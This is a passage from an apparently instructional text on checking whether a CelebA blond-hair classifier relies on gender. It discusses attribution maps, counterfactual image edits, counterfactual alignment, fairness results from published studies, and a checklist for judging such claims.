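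TCAV still depends on somebody thinking of the right concept. In the separate tests, scores for other concepts did not reveal a planted signal, and TCAV struggled with blur even when blur was supplied as the concept. Gender would be an easy concept to supply for CelebA, because the photographs already have a Male label. Delzer and Bender point out that the examples with and without the concept should come from the same class, because otherwise the direction mixes the concept with the class. An investigator could compare dark-haired men with dark-haired women, though their hair length would still differ.

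A good automatic score doesn't guarantee that a map will help anyone. *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) reports a large user study of this. According to Adebayo and colleagues' summary, attribution maps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training pictures, and the automatic scores correlated poorly with how well people performed with the maps.

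For hair colour, a fair trial would give investigators the maps and insertion curves of many classifiers, some that rely on gender and some that don't, and count how many of each kind they judge correctly. Training the classifiers is the easier part. One set could learn from photographs in which nearly every blond person is a woman, and another from equal numbers of all four combinations of gender and hair colour. Neither method guarantees the intended reliance, so someone would still have to measure it in each classifier without using the maps. For a hospital tag, a few lines of code can paste the tag into new pictures, but it is much harder to change a person's gender in a photograph while keeping the hair the same.

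## Confirming reliance by changing the feature

An attribution map can suggest that a classifier relies on gender. The direct test is to edit photographs so that only gender changes, then run the classifier on them. Each edited photograph is a counterfactual, which shows how the same person might have looked if one thing had been different.

### Four versions of each photograph

The investigator edits the hair as well as the gender so that she can compare the effect of gender with that of hair color. She makes four versions of each portrait, combining blond or dark hair with a woman's or a man's features, and records the difference *z* between the blond and dark logits for each.

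Here is an example in which all the figures are invented. Over 200 portraits, a classifier's maps put 70% of the attribution on the hair, which covers 25% of the picture. Its insertion score is 0.85, compared with 0.55 for random orders. These results look good, but the edited portraits give the following average values of *z*:

| | Woman's features | Man's features |
|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 3.0 | 0.6 |
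| Dark hair | −2.0 | −3.6 |

Going from dark hair to blond raises *z* by 5.0 for women and 4.2 for men. Going from a man's features to a woman's raises it by 2.4 when the hair is blond and by 1.6 when it is dark. The classifier relies mostly on hair colour, but for blond people the gender effect is about half as large as the hair effect.

All four averages fall on the correct side of zero, so they don't show how many individual answers change. If the values of *z* are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5, the classifier will call 2% of the blond women dark-haired, and 34% of the same women when their features are changed to a man's.

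Some of the 2.4 shift may come from the editing itself. To check, the investigator can run the editing program without asking for any change. Suppose this lowers *z* by 0.3. She can also ask people whether the gender edit altered the hair. If it moved the colour a tenth of the way from blond to dark, that would account for about 0.5 of the shift. Subtracting both leaves 1.6, still a substantial effect.

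She also has to decide whether to change hair length. If the edited men keep their long hair, the result applies only to the face, and she needs a separate edit to test length.

### Edited photographs from CelebA

In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) made both kinds of edit for a blond-hair classifier. They altered CelebA test photographs with InstructPix2Pix, a 2023 program that edits pictures according to written instructions such as "turn the woman into a man". They call the edited attribute sex and define it by visible features such as facial hair, jawline and brow ridge.

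Five people then checked 720 pairs of original and edited photographs and kept 230. They rejected 57% of the pairs whose original showed a woman and 80% of those whose original showed a man. Five other people reviewed the 230 remaining pairs. They judged that the sex had changed correctly in 96.5% of them, and that blond hair, grey hair and smiling had stayed the same in 96.0% on average.

An ordinary ResNet-18 changed its answer for 10.3% of the pairs, or about 24 of the 230. This is much more direct evidence of reliance on gender than an attribution map can give. Altered hair colour could explain some of the 24, because the 96.0% is an average over three attributes and the figure for blond hair alone may be lower. But the overall rate may understate the effect on blond people. If half of the surviving originals are blond and account for all the changed answers, the rate for blond people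 is about 20%.

To change hair length, Jung and colleagues painted strokes on 160 photographs to mark where hair should be added or removed, and a second program turned the strokes into realistic hair or background. The classifier changed its answer for 15.3% of these photographs. With so few photographs, the difference between 10.3% and 15.3% could be due to chance.

They also tested two ways of reducing the effect. The first, counterfactual pairing, trains a network to give a photograph and its edited version the same output. The second does the same and also trains the network to match an ordinary network's internal representation of the picture, averaged over both versions. In this table, the gap is the largest difference, in percentage points, between how often men and women with the same hair label get a particular answer.

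| Training | Changed by sex edit | Changed by length edit | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.26% | 15.27% | 47.10 |
| Counterfactual pairing | 2.53% | 20.37% | 51.01 |
| Pairing with the further target | 4.44% | 10.85% | 13.23 |

Counterfactual pairing nearly eliminated the classifier's response to the sex edit, but didn't make its performance more equal between men and women. Jung and colleagues suggest that the network came to rely more on hair length, which the edit doesn't deliberately change. For example, suppose a classifier predicts blond hair when *z* = 4*h* − 5*s* − 1 is positive, where *h* is 1 for blond hair and *s* is 1 for short hair, and both are otherwise 0. Editing only the face never changes its prediction. But if 90% of blond men and 10% of blond women have short hair, it correctly labels only 10% of the blond men, compared with 90% of the blond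 women.

The 2.53% may also be too favourable. The same program made the training and test edits, so the network could have learned to ignore that program's style of editing. Testing on edits from a different program would show whether the improvement carries over.

### Counterfactual alignment

The edits so far change a chosen feature and measure the effect on the classifier's answer. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) instead edits a picture until the classifier's answer changes, then uses other classifiers to find out which features the edit altered.

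The edits require an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained separately from the classifier. The encoder compresses a picture into a list of numbers, its latent code *c*₀, and the decoder *D* turns the code back into a picture. The method finds the direction in which the code would raise the classifier's output *f_b* fastest, and moves the opposite way:

$$c_\lambda = c_0 - \lambda\,\frac{\partial f_b(D(c_0))}{\partial c}.$$

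The program increases λ until the output has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise again. Because the decoder mostly produces plausible faces, the change usually appears as a recognisable feature. When Cohen and colleagues changed the pixels directly, small swirls appeared on the face and lowered the "smiling" output without altering anything a person would recognise.

They then run a second classifier *f*₁ on the picture before and after the edit and calculate the relative change:

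$$R = \frac{f_1(D(c_\lambda)) - f_1(D(c_0))}{f_b(D(c_\lambda)) - f_b(D(c_0))}.$$

A value near 1 means both outputs fell together, 0 means the second output didn't change, and a negative value means it rose. Both terms use the decoder's version of the picture, so detail lost in compression doesn't count as part of the edit.

Suppose the latent code contains only *h* for blond hair and *m* for a man's features, and the classifier computes *z* = 4*h* − 5*m* − 1. The edit starts from a blond woman, with *h* = 1 and *m* = 0. When the probability of "blond" has fallen by 0.6, *h* is 0.65 and *m* is 0.44. If a second classifier outputs *m*, the relative change is 0.44/(−0.6) = −0.73. If the first classifier instead computes 4*h* − 1, the edit changes only the hair and the relative change is 0.

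Cohen and colleagues tested the method by adding 0.3 times the output of an "arched eyebrows" classifier to the output of a "smiling" classifier. For the picture they show, the relative change of the eyebrow output rose from 0.01 to 0.97. The method clearly detected the planted feature. The eyebrow output accounted for 0.3 × 0.97, or 29%, of the fall in the combined classifier's output, so 0.97 doesn't measure how much that classifier relies on the feature.

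For CelebA's attributes, relative change often differed from the correlation between labels. The "big nose" and "male" labels are strongly correlated, but lowering the "big nose" output left the "male" output unchanged on average. Lowering the "pointy nose" output also lowered the "smiling" output, with a relative change of 0.29, although those labels are only weakly correlated.

For blond hair, they compared an ordinary network with one trained by group DRO. The relative change of the "male" output was −0.052 for the ordinary network and 0.025 for the other, over 1,024 test photographs. The shift towards zero fits the idea that group DRO reduced reliance on gender, but both values are small. When the ordinary network's probability of "blond" fell by 0.6, the probability of "male" rose by only about 0.03. (The paper says a quarter of the sample were blond men. That would be 256 people, more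 than the 180 in CelebA's test set, so the sample must have repeated some photographs or been less balanced.)

A small value like this doesn't rule out substantial reliance on gender. The autoencoder may be able to change hair colour more easily than a face, in which case the edit will mostly change the hair. The "male" classifier's output may also be so close to 0 or 1 that it barely changes, since a logit that rises from −8 to −5 increases the probability only from 0.0003 to 0.007. Recording logits instead of probabilities would avoid this second problem. In a published matrix of 13 attributes, the relative change in the "male" output was at most 0.01 in size for nine of the other twelve, including heavy make-up.

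A large value can also be misleading if the second classifier relies on a spurious feature of its own, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. A gender classifier trained on CelebA may treat blond hair as a sign of a woman. If the gender classifier's output rises by 0.2 when blond hair turns dark, the classifier that computes 4*h* − 1 gets a relative change of −0.3 instead of 0, even though that classifier ignores gender. Training the gender classifier on equal numbers of blond men and blond women would make this error less likely.

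On Waterbirds, the output of a classifier for water backgrounds had a relative change of 0.35 for an ordinary network, 0.25 for group DRO and 0.42 for a third method. The networks with lower values classified the two kinds of bird more accurately.

### A pointy nose and a big nose

Cohen and colleagues also used edits to find a difference between two classifiers that heatmaps did not show. They computed maps for the "pointy nose" and "big nose" outputs on the same face, using input gradients, IG and guided backpropagation. With each method, both maps highlighted the nose. But when they edited faces to lower the "pointy nose" output, the "big nose" output rose, with an average relative change of −0.86, so the two classifiers use the same pixels but respond to them in nearly opposite ways.

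The comparison of maps covers only one face, and signed maps might have distinguished the classifiers better. If one output were exactly the negative of the other, every IG attribution would have the opposite sign, but a heatmap showing only their sizes would hide this. The edited pictures show that the classifiers respond to the shape of the nose, because the shape visibly changes, whereas even a signed map would not show this. Hair colour and hair length also share pixels, so an edit could separate them in the same way.

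### What else an edit changes

An edit is useful only if it changes the intended feature and little else. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, found this difficult when they tested a smiling classifier. They looked for a direction **d** in a generator's latent code that added make-up, a beard or another attribute, and measured the average change in the classifier's output:

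$$S = \mathbb{E}_c\big[f(G(c + \mathbf{d})) - f(G(c))\big],$$

where *G* turns a code into a picture. Adding or removing make-up sometimes also changed the hair or the beard, because these attributes go together in CelebA. A large *S* could therefore mean that the classifier responded to the make-up or to one of the accompanying changes. They suggested asking people which differences they noticed. They also counted changes from "smiling" to "not smiling" separately from changes in the other direction, since the two can cancel in an average.

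Denton and colleagues chose not to edit the Male attribute. They argued that editing it would treat gender as two obvious categories and would only alter a set of features that CelebA's celebrities happen to share. They recommended editing observable features instead. This also makes the test clearer, because a shift caused by adding a beard identifies the cue more precisely than one caused by changing "gender".

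In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) found that shortening the hair in their generated faces also made the faces look more masculine, because the latent directions for hair length and gender overlapped. They tried to remove the overlap by subtracting the part of the hair direction that lies along the gender direction. For example, suppose the latent code has two numbers, the hair direction is (1, 0) and the gender direction is (0.6, 0.8). One step along the hair direction raises the gender score by 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 times the gender direction from the hair direction gives (0.64, −0.48), which still changes hair length but not the gender score. In the generated faces, this correction made the unwanted change much less visible.

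Because the correction might not have worked, they had people rate every picture for gender, hair length, skin tone and other attributes, and used those ratings instead of the generator's intended values. They removed ambiguous and fake-looking pictures, which left 5,713 of the 8,000. They then used a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each attribute while holding the other rated attributes constant. It can't adjust for attributes nobody rated, such as earrings, which they later realised might have mattered.

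Their results also show how comparing groups of real photographs can point to the wrong feature. In photographs of members of parliament, two gender classifiers made the most errors on darker-skinned women, but skin tone was correlated with hair length in those photographs. In the generated faces, skin tone had no consistent effect, but errors were more common for women with shorter hair.

Recent image editors mostly use diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise in many steps. They produce more convincing faces but can still inherit correlations from their training data. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that its "male" edit removes make-up but keeps long hair, since CelebA includes men with long hair. The method suppresses edits that conflict with correlations in the data, while the comparison method added facial hair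 to women.

Blond men are one such unusual combination. When turning a blond woman into a man, an editor might barely change her, which would understate the classifier's reliance on gender, or it might darken her hair, which would overstate it. In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025), faces edited to look male lost lipstick and wavy hair as well as make-up. CelebA has no label for hair length, so its labels couldn't show whether that changed too.

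Some recent work controls the edits more tightly. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) instructs the editor to preserve the background, pose, clothing, expression and approximate age. A test of hair colour should also preserve the colour and length of the hair, and someone would still have to check the edited images for unwanted changes. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) applies several edits in sequence, such as smile, gender, glasses and hat, to see whether they interfere with one another. It also reverses edits, which suggests a test for a hair-colour classifier. After the editor changes a woman into a man and back, *z* should return to roughly its original value.

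Human checking can be expensive. At the stated rate of 1.2 cents per judgment, the roughly 520,000 judgments that Balakrishnan and colleagues collected would have cost about $6,200. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) used 555,000 judgments for 48,000 pairs of generated faces. For a smaller test, Jung and colleagues paid their annotators $360 in total. People can also miss alterations that affect a classifier, as the swirls in the pixel-level edits suggest, so the test still needs a control edit with no requested change.

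### Cheaper interventions

Given a hair mask, a simple program can recolour the hair without a generator and leave the face untouched. The eyebrows keep their old colour unless the program changes them too. Recolouring the hair and eyebrows separately would show whether the classifier uses the eyebrows.

The face is harder to change but easy to replace, because the portraits are aligned. An investigator could paste men's faces into photographs of blond women, and other women's faces into the same photographs as a control. Both versions have visible seams, so the difference between the classifier's average outputs on them should mostly reflect the faces. Covering the face is simpler, but the result depends on what fills the covered area, and signs of gender remain in the hair and clothes. Inserting hair and face in a fixed order has similar limits.

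The intervention has to alter the feature in question. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) used generated edits to find a bias involving skin colour in an "attractive" classifier trained on CelebA. It found almost no bias when it applied generic geometric transformations to the same photographs.

A balanced test set contains equal numbers of blond men, blond women, dark-haired men and dark-haired women. This prevents the large groups from hiding errors on the small one, but it doesn't change the photographs themselves. Matching men and women by hair length and shade would rule out some other explanations, although few of the blond men may have a close match.

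Retraining can show whether a correlation in the training data caused a network's reliance on a feature. Jung and colleagues gave some training photographs more weight to offset the imbalance between the groups. The share of answers that changed with the sex edit fell from 10.26% to 5.50%, and the gap between men and women fell from 47 to 24 points, while overall accuracy dropped by only 0.4 points. This suggests that the correlation caused much of the reliance, but the results apply only to the retrained network, and the original still has to be tested. The same is true of the networks that Serianni and colleagues retrained with weaker correlations.

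In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) look for the part of training that introduced the problem. They divided the training of a blond-hair classifier into ten stages and estimated how much each one helped the output predict gender. Retraining without the two most helpful stages lowered the log-likelihood of the gender label by 0.113, so the probability of the correct gender fell by about 11%. The method needs gradients and other records saved throughout training. The result is also ambiguous. Blond hair itself helps predict gender, so a network that had become worse at recognising blond hair could show the same fall.

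| Intervention | What it needs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Generated gender edit | A generator and people to check the pictures | Whether this model responds to the gender cues that changed |
| Recoloured hair | Hair masks | How strongly this model responds to hair colour |
| Pasted or covered face | Face masks and control pictures | Whether the face matters, but not which feature of it |
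| Balanced test set | Hair and gender labels | Whether accuracy differs between groups, whatever the cause |
| Retraining without the correlation | Training access and labels | Whether the correlation caused the problem, using a new model |

### Judging somebody else's claim

Someone reading a claim that a classifier uses hair instead of gender can check whether it comes with the following information:

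| What to look for | Why its absence matters |
|---|---|
| The IG baseline | Hair that resembles the baseline may be missing from the map |
| The canvas, and the output at both ends of the curve | The insertion score has no clear scale |
| The output used, preferably the logit difference | A single logit can hide reliance on gender |
| Averages over a stated sample and several training runs | The pictures may be favourable examples |
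| The score of random insertion orders | A high score may be no better than chance |
| Region shares, with the size of each region | Readers have to judge the maps by eye |
| Accuracy and number of people in all four groups | Failure on blond men may be hidden |
| At least one intervention, with its side effects measured | Nothing has tested reliance directly |

The last omission should lower confidence the most, followed by a missing sample. A missing baseline or canvas matters less when the model is public, because readers can repeat the calculation. It hardly matters if a careful edit has already shown that the output changes with gender.

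Showing that a model does *not* rely on gender takes stronger evidence than showing that it does. A consistent shift across many well-controlled edits establishes reliance, but finding no shift rules out only the cues that the edits changed. Even if none of 230 edited photographs changed the classifier's answer, the sample is small enough that the true rate of changed answers could be as high as about 1.3%. The logits could also be moving without crossing zero.
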